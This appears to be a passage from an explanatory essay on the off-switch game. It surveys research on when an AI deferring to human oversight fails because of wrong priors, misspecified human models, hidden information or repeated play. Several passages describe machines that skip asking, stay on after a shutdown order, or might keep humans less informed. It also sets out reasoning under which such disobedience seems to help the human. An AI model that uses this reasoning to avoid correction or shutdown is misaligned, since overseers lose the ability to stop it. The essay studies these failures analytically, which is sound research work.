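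In Milli and colleagues' simulations, every feature took a new random value for every action at every step, so an irrelevant feature couldn't stay correlated with a relevant one for long. Real features are often correlated. In another of Tien and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to bring a spoon to a person's mouth. Nearly all the training examples approached from the front, so moving the spoon further back usually brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward was higher the further back the spoon went, even past the mouth and behind the person's head.

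These experiments don't refute the case for a broad prior, because each learner kept only one reward function. An ideal Bayesian machine would have kept every reward function that fitted the examples. It would have detected that they implied different actions behind the head, and could then have asked. But Carey considers keeping all of them computationally intractable.

A prior can also be very broad and still leave out the true objective, and its breadth makes the omission harder to notice. Bobu and colleagues warn that the more a robot's hypotheses can express, the more often one of them will explain a person's input fairly well by accident. Suppose the newspaper robot's prior includes every possible timetable for keeping papers but no preference for particular issues. Every tenth day, when the newsletter comes out, the owner tells the robot to leave the pile, and it soon becomes sure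 that she likes to keep papers every tenth day. It obeys her for months. Then one newsletter comes out a day late, and the robot treats her order to keep it as a mistake and recycles the newsletter.

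## What happens when the machine has a wrong model of how people choose?

When the newsletter came out a day late, the robot could dismiss the owner's order to keep it because its model of her allowed for mistakes. Any machine that learns from people's choices has to decide how much each choice reflects what the person wants and how much is error. If the owner presses the off switch as the robot lifts the pile, she may want to keep the papers, or she may have misheard the question. The robot observes the same press either way, so what it learns depends on its model of how she chooses.

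### One press of the switch

Suppose two robots start 80% sure that the papers are rubbish, with the usual values of +5 and −15. Both assume that the owner is noisily rational, but one assumes a β of 2 and the other a β of 50, which would make her choices much noisier. Both ask her, and she presses the switch.

| | β = 2 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she stops the robot if the papers are rubbish | 7.6% | 48% |
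| Chance that she stops it if she wants them | 99.9% | 57% |
| Probability that she wants them, before the press | 20% | 20% |
| Probability that she wants them, after the press | 77% | 23% |
| Expected value of recycling them, after the press | −10.3 | +0.4 |
| Incentive to defer, Δ | +2.7 | −0.2 |

The robot that assumes a β of 2 treats the press as strong evidence that she wants the papers. The other robot treats it as very weak evidence and would need about 14 presses to shift its belief as far. That robot would still rather recycle the papers after she stops it, so by its own estimate it does better if it never asks.

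With these payoffs, the robot does its owner far more harm by underestimating her judgement than by overestimating it. If the true β is 2 and the robot assumes 50, it recycles the papers without asking, which is worth 1 to her on average, when asking would have been worth 3.7. If the true β is 50 and the robot assumes 2, it asks, and she gets 0.8 when recycling without asking would have given her 1.

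### When the noise level doesn't matter

Milli and colleagues state in Theorem 5 that a wrong β never changes what their maximum-likelihood robot does, but can change what the posterior-mean robot does.

A noisily rational human orders an action with probability proportional to e^(reward/β), where the reward is a sum of features weighted by θ. The probability of her orders therefore depends only on the ratio θ/β. If the robot assumes a β twice as large as the true one, its best estimate of θ also doubles. If the owner gives weights of 1 to floor space, 1 to fire safety and 5 to her family's obituaries, a robot with this wrong β might estimate 2, 2 and 10. Clearing half the pile then scores 10 instead of 5, but the scores of the alternatives double too, so clearing half is still best.

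The posterior-mean robot also has a prior over θ, which doesn't scale with β, so β determines how much weight each order gets relative to the prior. As β approaches zero, the orders outweigh almost any prior, and as β grows without limit, the robot acts on its prior alone.

Milli and colleagues suggest that this may explain why maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular method of inferring rewards, works well in practice. The method amounts to maximum likelihood with β fixed at 1, and in simple settings that choice does no harm. They also take this as a reason to prefer the approximate robot over the "optimal" one.

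This robustness has two limits. First, the proof requires that whenever the robot considers some θ possible, it also considers every rescaled version possible. The newspaper robot fails this condition because it allows only for values of +5 and −15. If its owner has refused twice and approved once, its maximum-likelihood guess is that she wants the papers gone if it assumes β is 2, but that she wants to keep them if it assumes β is 50. Second, a maximum-likelihood robot keeps a single estimate with no uncertainty around it, and Benavoli and colleagues showed that such a machine never does best by deferring to someone who errs. The robot is robust to a wrong β partly because it discards the uncertainty that would give it a reason to defer.

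### An owner who wants the opposite

A machine that assumes noisy rationality assumes that people are more likely to choose what they prefer, even if its β is wrong. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a machine could learn without this assumption.

They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, the whole process, biases included, that turns what she wants into what she does. Her behaviour is π = p(R), and the machine has to infer R from π. To make this as easy as possible, they assume the machine already knows π perfectly, so it can predict her every action and would learn nothing more by watching her for longer.

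Every reward function still fits. For any R, there is a planner that ignores R and produces π regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three especially simple explanations of the same behaviour, each of which would lead a machine to treat the off switch differently:

| Planner | Reward function | What a machine would conclude when she presses the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Does π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing is at stake |
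| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She is right, as always |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She is wrong, as always |

Suppose the owner stops the robot from taking papers that she values at 15. A rational person who wants to keep the papers would do this, but so would an anti-rational person who would gain 15 from losing them and reliably picks the worse option. Negating both the reward function and the planner, which maps rewards to actions, leaves every action unchanged. Wängberg and colleagues used anti-rational people to calculate the effect of errors, but the example also shows that a machine can't determine from a record of someone's choices, however long, whether to help her get what she chooses or prevent her from getting it.

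The usual solution to such problems is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Computing π from the true pair takes only one more step, so the true pair can't be much simpler than π. The three pairs in the table can all be built from π with a few lines of code, so they are among the simplest explanations available. The anti-rational version of the true pair is only a couple of minus signs longer than the original.

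The true pair of planner and reward function is probably much longer, because it has to record how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include that difference. People also disagree about which choices are rational, between cultures and sometimes from one conversation to the next, which suggests that the human policy π alone doesn't determine which choices are rational. The paper argues for this part of its case without proving it, and calls the conclusion a conjecture.

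Suppose a machine considers the rational owner and her mirror image equally likely. If the owner presses the switch, the action is equally likely to be worth −15 or +15 to her, so its expected value is zero. The expected value is also zero if she lets the machine go ahead. Her choice therefore can't change the machine's decision, and the machine has no reason to defer to her.

The theorem shows only that the two explanations are similar in length, and small differences matter because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program. If the minus signs add three bits, the anti-rational owner is one-eighth as probable as the rational one, and after a press the action is worth −11.7 on average, so the machine would choose to stop. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in. A different language could make the rational explanation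 the longer one, and nothing the owner does would show which language to use.

The machine needs an assumption about how people's choices relate to their good. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative assumptions* and compare the problem to Hume's point that statements about what is don't imply any statement about what ought to be. They don't regard the problem as hopeless, because people often agree when they judge one another's wishes and lapses. People must therefore share some normative assumptions, and designers could try to find a minimal set and build it in. Noisy rationality is one candidate. It rules out the mirror image, but it also assumes that people's errors are random, and many are not.

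### Errors that repeat

Random errors tend to cancel out over many observations, but a bias pushes in the same direction every time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that treats her smoking as noisily rational will predict her behaviour very well but be wrong about what she values.

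They concentrate on false beliefs and on inconsistency over time. They model inconsistency with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a person divides the value of anything d steps in the future by 1 + kd, where k measures her impatience. Suppose that clearing the newspapers would take the owner effort worth −3 today and give her a tidy hall worth +5 tomorrow. With k = 1, tomorrow's hall is worth only 2.5 to her today, which is less than the effort of 3, so she stops the robot. If the robot had asked a week earlier, the effort would have counted as −3/8 and the hall as 5/9, and she would have said yes. She can therefore go on intending to have the newspapers cleared soon while refusing each morning.

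Apart from the delay, clearing the pile is worth +2 to her. A robot that assumes noisy rationality with a β of 2 would expect someone with that value to refuse only 27% of the time, so five refusals in a row would have a probability of about 1 in 700. It soon concludes that she wants to keep the papers. Asking again doesn't help, because the impatience that misled the robot also determines her next answer. The error-rate threshold for deference assumed that the machine's estimate and the human's answer were separate sources of information, but when the machine has learned its estimate from answers with the same bias, both are wrong in the same cases.

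Evans and colleagues built a model that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and impatience at the same time. In one example, a simulated person eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that assumes her choices are consistent over time infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Their model can also explain the doughnuts as temptation, and it gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. The probability is only slightly above even because more sets of preferences fit the same behaviour when a model allows for more kinds of error. For example, a person who takes the long way round to the café may be avoiding the doughnut shop, or she may have set out for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

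They also showed 120 people earlier trips suggesting that the traveler liked the café, then asked them to explain such routes. The explanations participants rated highest involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's suggestion that people share assumptions about one another's weaknesses, although choosing a restaurant on a small map is a very easy test.

### How wrong the inferred objective can be

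No model of how people choose will ever be exactly right, so it matters a great deal whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct objective. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one on this question.

A machine can infer a badly wrong objective even when its model of how a person chooses is only slightly wrong. The error in the model can be measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts. A discouraging theorem applies to any problem with a continuous range of actions, any human model and any set of observations. For any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a possible person who stays within it in every situation, whatever her objective, and yet leads the machine to infer reward parameters with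 a squared error more than half of the largest possible.

In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether she prefers high or low numbers. She behaves exactly as the machine's model predicts unless θ is below 0.001, in which case she also very strongly prefers one particular number and those immediately around it. This range can be so narrow that the quirk rarely shows. But if the particular number is high and is the only choice the machine sees, the machine infers that she prefers high numbers. With a correct model, it would infer that θ is near zero. Hong and colleagues consider this error unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to affect exactly the actions that the machine observes.

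Their encouraging theorem excludes such people with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for an option rises, an action that has become less attractive can't become attractive again. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the error in the human model then halves the most that the inferred objective can be wrong by.

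Hong and colleagues simulated people with false beliefs or too little patience, in small grid worlds and in the video game Lunar Lander, and found that small errors in the machine's model of these people went with small errors in the reward it inferred. They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate these players, then gave the machine a series of human models ranging from near-perfect play to the imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the machine inferred where the players were trying to land.

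This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The machine only had to infer one number, the position of the landing pad. Its model of the human also improved by moving straight towards the correct model, which researchers can't arrange when they don't know what that is.

### Which errors a machine can tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out exactly which errors each standard human model can tolerate, given unlimited data. They distinguish a machine that needs to know only which plans are best for the person from one that needs to rank all plans correctly.

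- If the machine assumes perfect rationality, no error at all is tolerable. Even a correct model can't recover the full ranking, because many reward functions share the same best plan.
- If it assumes noisy rationality, it will identify the best plans as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. Her errors needn't follow the assumed formula.
- To get the full ranking under noisy rationality, the machine can be wrong about β and about nothing else.

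The tolerance for a wrong β agrees with Milli and colleagues' result, since the prior no longer matters with unlimited data. To decide whether to let someone switch it off, a machine generally needs the full ranking of plans, because it may be comparing two that are both far from the best, such as a flawed action and an early shutdown.

None of the standard models tolerates an error in the discount factor, which sets how much the person cares about later rewards, or in the transition rule, which describes what her actions lead to. Skalse and Abate proved this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), though in 2022 they had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would still lead to a similar ranking of plans. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all plans identically, to 1, where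 the rankings are opposite. If the assumed discount factor or transition rule is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function can't be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one, and two reward functions that far apart are almost unrelated.

A machine that is slightly wrong about how its owner discounts the future can infer a preference she doesn't have. Suppose she can borrow 900 now and repay 1,000 one step later. If she multiplies the value of anything one step away by 0.9, the loan is worth nothing to her. If her true factor is 0.89, the loan is worth 900 − 890 = +10, and she borrows whenever she can. A machine that assumes 0.9 can't explain her borrowing by the money, so it infers that she enjoys being in debt and that each loan gives her 10 points of enjoyment. If her factor were 0.899, a loan ten times as large would produce the same error. Published estimates of how people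 discount the future cover a fairly wide range, so real errors would be much larger.

Another theorem in the 2024 paper concerns small errors of any kind in the observed behaviour. It shows that in every human model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including noisy rationality, some people with almost opposite rankings behave almost identically. One reason is that people with only a faint preference, whether for a tidy hall or a cluttered one, choose nearly at random. These people lose little if the machine guesses wrong, because they hardly mind either way. The loan is a more serious case, since the amounts at stake can be large.

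Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring the error in the reward by ordinary squared distance, under which a faint preference and its exact opposite count as close together. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and they don't establish when log-concavity holds. With five actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, their own formula for an error in the discount factor limits the divergence to 500, which is too high to guarantee anything useful about the inferred reward.

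Much of the disagreement arises because the papers let the machine consider different sets of objectives. Hong and colleagues' machine had to infer only one number, the position of the pad, so a player who misjudged gravity could mislead it only about that. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including ones that reward debt. They acknowledge that a smaller set might remove some of their negative results if it contains the true objective.

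A broad prior is less likely to omit the owner's true objective, as the earlier examples of missing features showed, but it also gives the machine more ways to misread a bias as a preference. If the prior excludes a love of debt, for example, the machine will correctly attribute her borrowing to error or impatience.

A machine may also be wrong about which options the person had. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues showing that this mistake can be catastrophic for reward inference. The newspaper owner might tell the robot to leave the pile because she doesn't know it can clear half. If the robot assumes she does know, it will conclude that she wants to keep all of it.

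### Informative mistakes

A person's errors can reveal how much she wants something. If the owner is perfectly rational, she refuses to let the robot take her papers whether she would lose 1 point or 15, so the robot learns only that she wants to keep them. If she is noisily rational with a β of 5, she refuses 55% of the time when the papers are worth 1 point to her and 95% of the time when they are worth 15. After enough mornings, the robot can tell the two cases apart by how often she refuses. This matters because its incentive to defer depends on the size of the possible loss.

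Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that this happens with many kinds of bias. They simulated people with known reward functions, because nobody can check a machine's inferences against a real person's reward function. The simulated people had biases such as impatience, optimism, an illusion of control and a stronger reaction to losses than to gains. They generated 20 small random decision problems, each with 64 possible reward functions, and calculated exactly how much an ideal Bayesian machine would learn from watching each kind of person.

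When the machine knew the person's bias and watched her for 30 steps, every type of bias except the one based on gains and losses had at least one strength at which she taught the machine more than a rational person would have. Optimism taught it the most. Chan and colleagues also describe a driver who looks only a short way ahead. If she likes speed, she starts to overtake and so reveals her preference, whereas a far-sighted driver merges and stays in lane whether or not she likes speed.

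These gains depend on having the right model of how the person chooses. When the machine treated a biased person as noisily rational, it could end up with worse beliefs than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its prior. Knowing the kind of bias helped a great deal, even when the machine was wrong about how strong the bias was. Chan and colleagues conclude that researchers should study people's actual biases, since it is probably easier to model irrational people than to make them rational.

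The benefit also takes time. The newspaper owner's robot learns more because she makes mistakes, but only if it keeps asking her for long enough to see how often she makes them.

### People who are still learning

A machine could try to learn the biases along with the preferences. Hong and colleagues report that Rohin Shah and others tried this in 2019, using demonstrations from many similar tasks, and concluded that it is difficult without some prior knowledge of the biases. Some knowledge of this kind has to come from outside the data, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann give.

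Researchers have since looked for weaker assumptions. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a person who is still learning how to get what she wants. In one version she is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that her average shortfall relative to the best fixed strategy in hindsight shrinks towards zero. In another, her behaviour gradually approaches that of a noisily rational person. They prove that some methods of inferring her preferences have guarantees in these settings, and that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

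The assumption is now about where a person's choices are heading rather than how she errs at each step. This suits a machine that is new to its user. In her first week, the newspaper owner may stop the robot constantly because she doesn't yet know what it will do with the papers. A robot with a fixed human model would give those refusals as much weight as later ones, while one that expects her to improve could learn more from what she does after a few months.

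The owner could still be anti-rational, with real wishes that are the reverse of what they seem. She would then get better with practice at choosing what is worst for her, and the robot would see the same refusals in the same order as if she were getting better at choosing what she wants. To rule this out, the robot's designers still have to assume that practice brings people closer to what they want.

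## Is a correct prior enough for deference?

Suppose the newspaper robot's designers have avoided all these mistakes. Its prior gives every possible objective the right probability, and it knows exactly how its owner makes decisions. It can still have a reason to act without asking her if one of the off-switch theorem's other assumptions fails. The theorem also assumes that the owner knows everything relevant that the robot knows, that asking her takes no time or effort, that the game ends after one decision, and that the robot maximises expected utility.

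### When only the machine has seen the code

In the original game, the human knows U, the value of the action to her. In practice, U often depends on facts that only the machine has checked. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) extends the off-switch game to cover this. In this version, the state of the world is random, and both players know the probability of each state. The human and the machine each make a private observation, which may reveal something about the state. As before, the machine then acts, shuts down or waits for the human's decision. Both players receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead.

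Garber and colleagues look for the pair of strategies with the highest expected payoff. Asking is still free, and the human is still rational.

In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

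| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the old system, while legacy code on the new system just fails to delete the files. Not running the code has a payoff of 0.

If the assistant always waits, the human learns nothing about the code from its question. Running unknown code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she approves. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

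The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. The human again approves on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0. The expected payoff is now (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other pair of strategies does as well.

When the code is legacy, the assistant knows it is worth either +3 or −1, so the formulas give G = 1.5 and L = 0.5. If the human knew U, asking would be worth 1.5, compared with 1 for running the code at once. But this human decides as if the code might be modern. She refuses on version 1.0, where the legacy code would have worked, and approves on version 2.0, where it fails. She is wrong about legacy code every time, although she is rational given what she knows. With these values of G and L, the assistant would stop deferring to anyone who erred more than 25% of the time.

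The failure to defer helps the human by the game's own measure, because it raises the shared payoff from 1 to 7/4. Knowing which code the assistant has would help her even more. She could then make every decision correctly, and an assistant that always waited would earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

Garber and colleagues still see a reason to worry, because the payoff function may be only the closest match to what the human acts to maximise and may leave out some of her preferences. For example, if running legacy code on version 2.0 also damaged a backup that the payoffs didn't account for, the assistant would still run it without asking.

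### Better information, less deference

Garber and colleagues call a player's observation *redundant* if it reveals nothing about the state beyond what the other player's observation reveals. If the machine's observations are redundant, there is a best pair of strategies in which the machine always waits, and if the human's are redundant, there is a best pair in which the machine never waits (Proposition 4.3). The original off-switch game guarantees deference because its human knows everything relevant that the machine knows.

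This suggests that a machine should defer more as the human learns more, but Proposition 4.9 shows that it can defer less. In a variant of the file-deletion game, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

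If the human can see only the first digit of her version number, she approves if it is 2.0 and refuses otherwise. The assistant always waits, and the expected payoff is 1.

If the human can see the full version number, she can also approve on version 1.1, which gains 3 when the code is type B. But this makes her answers wrong for type A code on both older versions, since she approves it on 1.1 and refuses it on 1.0. The assistant therefore runs type A code without asking and asks her only about type B. The expected payoff rises to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the assistant had kept asking about both types. The human is better off for knowing more, but she now makes only half of the decisions.

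Giving the machine less information can also make it defer less (Proposition 4.11). In the example Garber and colleagues use to prove this, an assistant offers to fix all the bugs in a person's code, at the risk of adding new ones. The code has few, some or many bugs. The fix always benefits a novice, but it benefits an expert only if there are many bugs and otherwise leaves the expert worse off. An assistant that can tell the three cases apart acts without asking when there are many bugs and asks otherwise, which gives the human an expected payoff of 11/6. An assistant that can't tell "some" from "many" asks only when there are few, and the expected payoff falls to 5/3. If it asked every time, an expert wouldn't know how many bugs there were and would always refuse, even when there were many.

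Communication solves the problem if there is enough of it. When the machine can report everything it has observed, there is again a best pair of strategies in which it always waits (Corollary 5.7). A slightly better channel may not help, however. By Proposition 5.8, letting the machine send one more message can make it defer less. In the proof, the machine might observe either of two rare dangers or a common, milder situation. With no way to tell them apart for the human, it always waits. With two messages, it can tell her which danger it has found, and it acts without asking in the common situation. (The payoffs as printed leave a tie, so always waiting would do just as well, but raising one of them slightly breaks it.)

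If both players use the best pair of strategies, extra information never lowers their expected payoff. That guarantee fails if the human ignores what the machine's question reveals. Garber and colleagues show that giving such a human more information can leave her worse off, so a machine designed to help her might have an incentive to keep her less informed.

### A warning that the human ignores

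In the file-deletion game, the machine can do no better for the human than stay silent unless the two can communicate better. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a case in which silence harms the human. A warehouse robot is about to make a fast grasp from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the grasp will probably topple the stack. The operator can't see this.

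For this operator, a hazardous grasp is worth −840 on average and a safe one +430. She knows that 30% of proposals are hazardous, so she values an unknown one at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would let it go ahead. If she doesn't treat the robot's question as a warning, asking reduces the payoff by 100 and doesn't change her decision. The robot therefore goes ahead without asking, and she loses 840 on average when the grasp is hazardous.

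Both players have the correct prior, and the robot has made the better choice given how she would respond. But they could have done better by agreeing that the robot would ask only when it found a hazard. She would then stop it whenever it asked. The robot assigns a 50% chance to her minding the hazard, so asking would avoid an average loss of 0.5 × 840 = 420 but lose 100, for a net gain of 320. Hazards arise 30% of the time, so the agreement would gain an average of 0.3 × 320 = 96 per proposal. Under the agreement, asking is worthwhile if the chance that she minds is above 100/840, or about 12%.

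The example depends on the robot having only two options, to ask or to go ahead. In the original off-switch game, it had a third option, to drop the plan. Tong shows that the problem can also fade with repetition, because the operator learns from toppled stacks. The robot could ask even when it knows she will ignore the question, and accept a worse result that time so that she takes the next question seriously.

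### A hundred rounds

Repeating the game gives the machine a different reason not to shut down. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a game of 100 rounds in which the machine can take one of two actions or do nothing each round. In the first round, the machine proposes one action, and the human tells it to shut down. It would obey in a one-round game. Here it has 99 rounds left and the other action might be useful, so it stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round and then proposes the other action.

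Suppose the newspaper robot could also wash the dishes, and that this is equally likely to be worth +2 or −2 a day to its owner. If she tells it to shut down when it offers to recycle the papers, obeying is worth 0. Staying on and asking about the dishes the next day has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 × 99 = 99.

Disobeying is good for the human in this model. But the model assumes that an idle robot does no harm and that she wants it off only because she dislikes its proposal. If she tried to turn the robot off because its battery was overheating, it would wrongly conclude that she disliked its proposal.

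Freedman and Gleave's repair gives the human a third answer, "wait", which tells the robot to drop this action but stay on. A rational owner who wants her dishes washed will say "wait". If she says "off", the robot can conclude that neither action would help her, so it gains nothing by staying on. It also loses nothing, because the model has no penalty for idling. The robot is therefore indifferent between staying on and shutting down, and any chance that she said "off" by mistake gives it a reason to stay on and ask again.

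Mistakes also become more likely as plans get longer. Freedman and Gleave give the example of a person who wrongly shuts the machine down 10% of the time when its plan is good, and argue that people will make more errors about long, complicated plans. Suppose Harriet judges each step of a plan correctly 99% of the time, and a single misjudged step makes her answer wrong. Her answer to a 50-step plan will be wrong about 39% of the time, which is above the 31% error rate at which Robbie would stop deferring to her about the first hotel.

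If Robbie knows her error rate and has the right prior, ignoring her when she is this unreliable helps her on average. As a workaround, Freedman and Gleave suggest asking her only about small, simple steps. A commenter on their post objects that small steps aren't always easy to judge. Someone who had to approve each bit that a machine sent over the internet wouldn't know what she was agreeing to.

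### The price of a question

Asking about every small step also takes a lot of the human's time. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a sofa cushion. It would do nothing its owner disliked, but it would be so annoying as to be practically useless.

If each question costs c and the human never errs, deferring is worth G − c, so the incentive to defer becomes

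Δ = min(G, L) − c

The machine asks only if c is less than min(G, L). Robbie would ask about the first hotel only if c were below 8, and about the second only if c were below 0.5. If Harriet errs at a rate ε, the limit on c falls to min(G, L) − ε(G + L). With a 5% error rate, the limit for the first hotel is 6.7.

The prior determines G and L, so it also determines how much inconvenience a question can cause before the machine stops asking. Suppose a question reduces Harriet's utility by 1, and Robbie believes a hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to her. If he is right, booking it without asking gives her 40 on average, slightly more than the 39.5 she would get if he asked. If the true range is −40 to 60, booking it without asking gives her 10 on average, compared with 17 if he asked.

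In a repeated game, the robot may be able to use one answer many times. If the owner wants the same thing every morning for n mornings, asking once is worth n × min(G, L) − c more than never asking. If c is 0.2, the robot that is 99% sure about the newspapers wouldn't ask about a single pile, but with 100 piles to come it would gain 15 by asking, so it asks on the first morning. If the owner never errs, the robot has no reason to ask again.

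A robot that doesn't ask may still shut down when its owner tells it to, and Freedman and Gleave doubt that such behaviour should count as a failure. They propose treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, since the machines in their examples usually pause or become more cautious, and are unlikely to carry out a plan that the human has just rejected. This is reassuring about the robot that stays on to ask about the dishes, but less so when questions are burdensome, because the machine then acts before the human can reject anything. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies the related problem of when to use a limited supply of human oversight.

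### When a machine would rather not know

A machine might avoid the human's answer even when the answer is free. Neth points out that Good's theorem, which says that free evidence is never worth refusing, applies only to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update by Bayes' rule.

This affects deference only if the machine hears the answer and then makes its own choice, as Neth acknowledges in a footnote. If the machine instead carries out the decision of a human who never errs, the result is at least as good as acting or shutting down in every possible case, so even a very cautious machine would defer.

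**Sensitivity to risk.** Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, an agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of getting it. If the function leaves the probability unchanged, this is ordinary expected utility. A risk-averse agent might square the probability, which gives unlikely improvements much less weight.

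Suppose the newspaper robot uses squares, thinks there is only a 20% chance that the papers are rubbish, and knows that its owner gives the wrong answer 3% of the time. Without her answer, it leaves the pile alone, which is worth 0. If she said yes, it would be 89% sure that the papers were rubbish, and even with its aversion to risk it would recycle them. Before it asks, it therefore expects a 2.4% chance of losing 15 because she has misled it, a 19.4% chance of gaining 5, and otherwise 0. It values asking at

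−15 + 0.976² × 15 + 0.194² × 5 ≈ −0.52

so it prefers not to hear her answer. Measured by ordinary expected utility, asking would have been worth +0.61 to her. Her loss is small, and she keeps her papers.

A machine with too little evidence to settle on one probability may use a range instead, known as an imprecise probability. Suppose the robot is 80% sure that the papers are rubbish, but knows only that its owner's error rate is between 10% and 60%. It judges each option by the worst case in that range. Recycling the papers without asking is worth +1. If the robot asks and she says yes, the chance that they are rubbish could be as low as 73%, which would make recycling them worth −0.45, so it would leave them. It would also leave them if she said no. Since it would give up the +1 whatever she answered, the robot recycles the papers without asking.

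Whether this harms her depends on her error rate, which the robot doesn't know. If she errs 10% of the time, following her answer would have been worth 3.3, so she loses 2.3. If she errs 60% of the time, following her answer would have been worth −0.2, so she is better off by 1.2 because the robot didn't ask.

Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable for large problems, and any physical machine can malfunction. Neth expects sufficiently advanced machines to realise this and assign some probability to updating wrongly. However small that probability, there will be some decision for which the machine does better to refuse free information.

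If Harriet's answer about the second hotel is always right but Robbie has a 2% chance of misinterpreting it and doing the opposite of what she says, hearing her answer before choosing is worth 39.68. This is the same as deferring to a Harriet who errs 2% of the time. Booking at once is worth 40, so if Robbie is right about his own unreliability, he serves her better by booking without hearing her answer.

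A referee suggested to Neth that developers could avoid building machines with unusual attitudes to risk and uncertainty. Neth replies that many people have these attitudes and might want their machines to share them. Nobody would choose to give a machine doubts about its own updating, but a capable machine may have good reason to doubt it. Letting Harriet's answer control the booking directly would be better than having Robbie ignore her. His reasoning couldn't then distort it, and asking her would again be worth 40.5.

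## Can a machine be designed to defer even when its prior is wrong?

If Harriet's answer controls the booking directly, Robbie can't misread it, but his prior still determines whether he asks her. Researchers have proposed several ways to make a machine defer even when its prior is wrong, but each needs some other part of the design to be right.

### Making the machine less certain

The simplest idea is to give the machine more uncertainty than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who programs a robot for a customer she hasn't met. She knows from market research how U varies between customers, and she expects the customer to give the robot a noisy signal of their own U. If the designer makes the robot overestimate the noise, it will learn less from the signal and stay uncertain about U.

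They calculated that making the robot more uncertain strengthens its incentive to defer, but that the robot is worth most to the customer when its uncertainty matches the correct posterior. Suppose a robot expects an action to be worth 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the customer's judgement has an error of s = 0.5. If the robot's belief is correct, asking her is worth 0.973 and acting is worth 1, so it should act. If its designers double the standard deviation to 1, it will ask, and she will lose 0.027 on average. But if the correct standard deviation was 1, the same change gains her 0.054 on average.

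The loss grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose between, because a veto lets a person block a bad proposal but not find a better one. Suppose only one of ten hotels suits Harriet and Robbie has learned nothing about her taste. He has a one in ten chance of proposing the right hotel, and if he proposes any other, she can only refuse it.

Widening a machine's prior can make it defer even when the prior's average is wrong. Robbie believed that a hotel was worth between −10 and 90 when the true range was −40 to 60, so he booked it without asking Harriet, who erred 5% of the time. If his designers widen his range to between −24 and 104, the highest error rate at which he still asks her rises from 1.2% to just over 5%. He then asks her, even though his average is still 30 points too high.

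Asking leaves Harriet 6.7 better off if the true range is −40 to 60, and 1.55 worse off if Robbie's original range was right. The change is worth making if the designers give the lower range more than a 19% chance of being right. But designers who think this already have a wider prior than the one they gave Robbie, and could have given him that prior instead.

Widening a belief also doesn't make the machine more likely to defer if the extra probability goes to objectives under which the action is good. The machine with the sign error could become twice as unsure how good its risky action was and still assign no probability to the action being bad. The designers therefore have to know in which direction the prior might be wrong.

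### Testing the model first

Milli and colleagues propose that the robot test its model of the human before relying on it. The test works because their maximum-likelihood robot follows any first order that some θ in its model would explain:

1. The robot obeys every order during a trial period.
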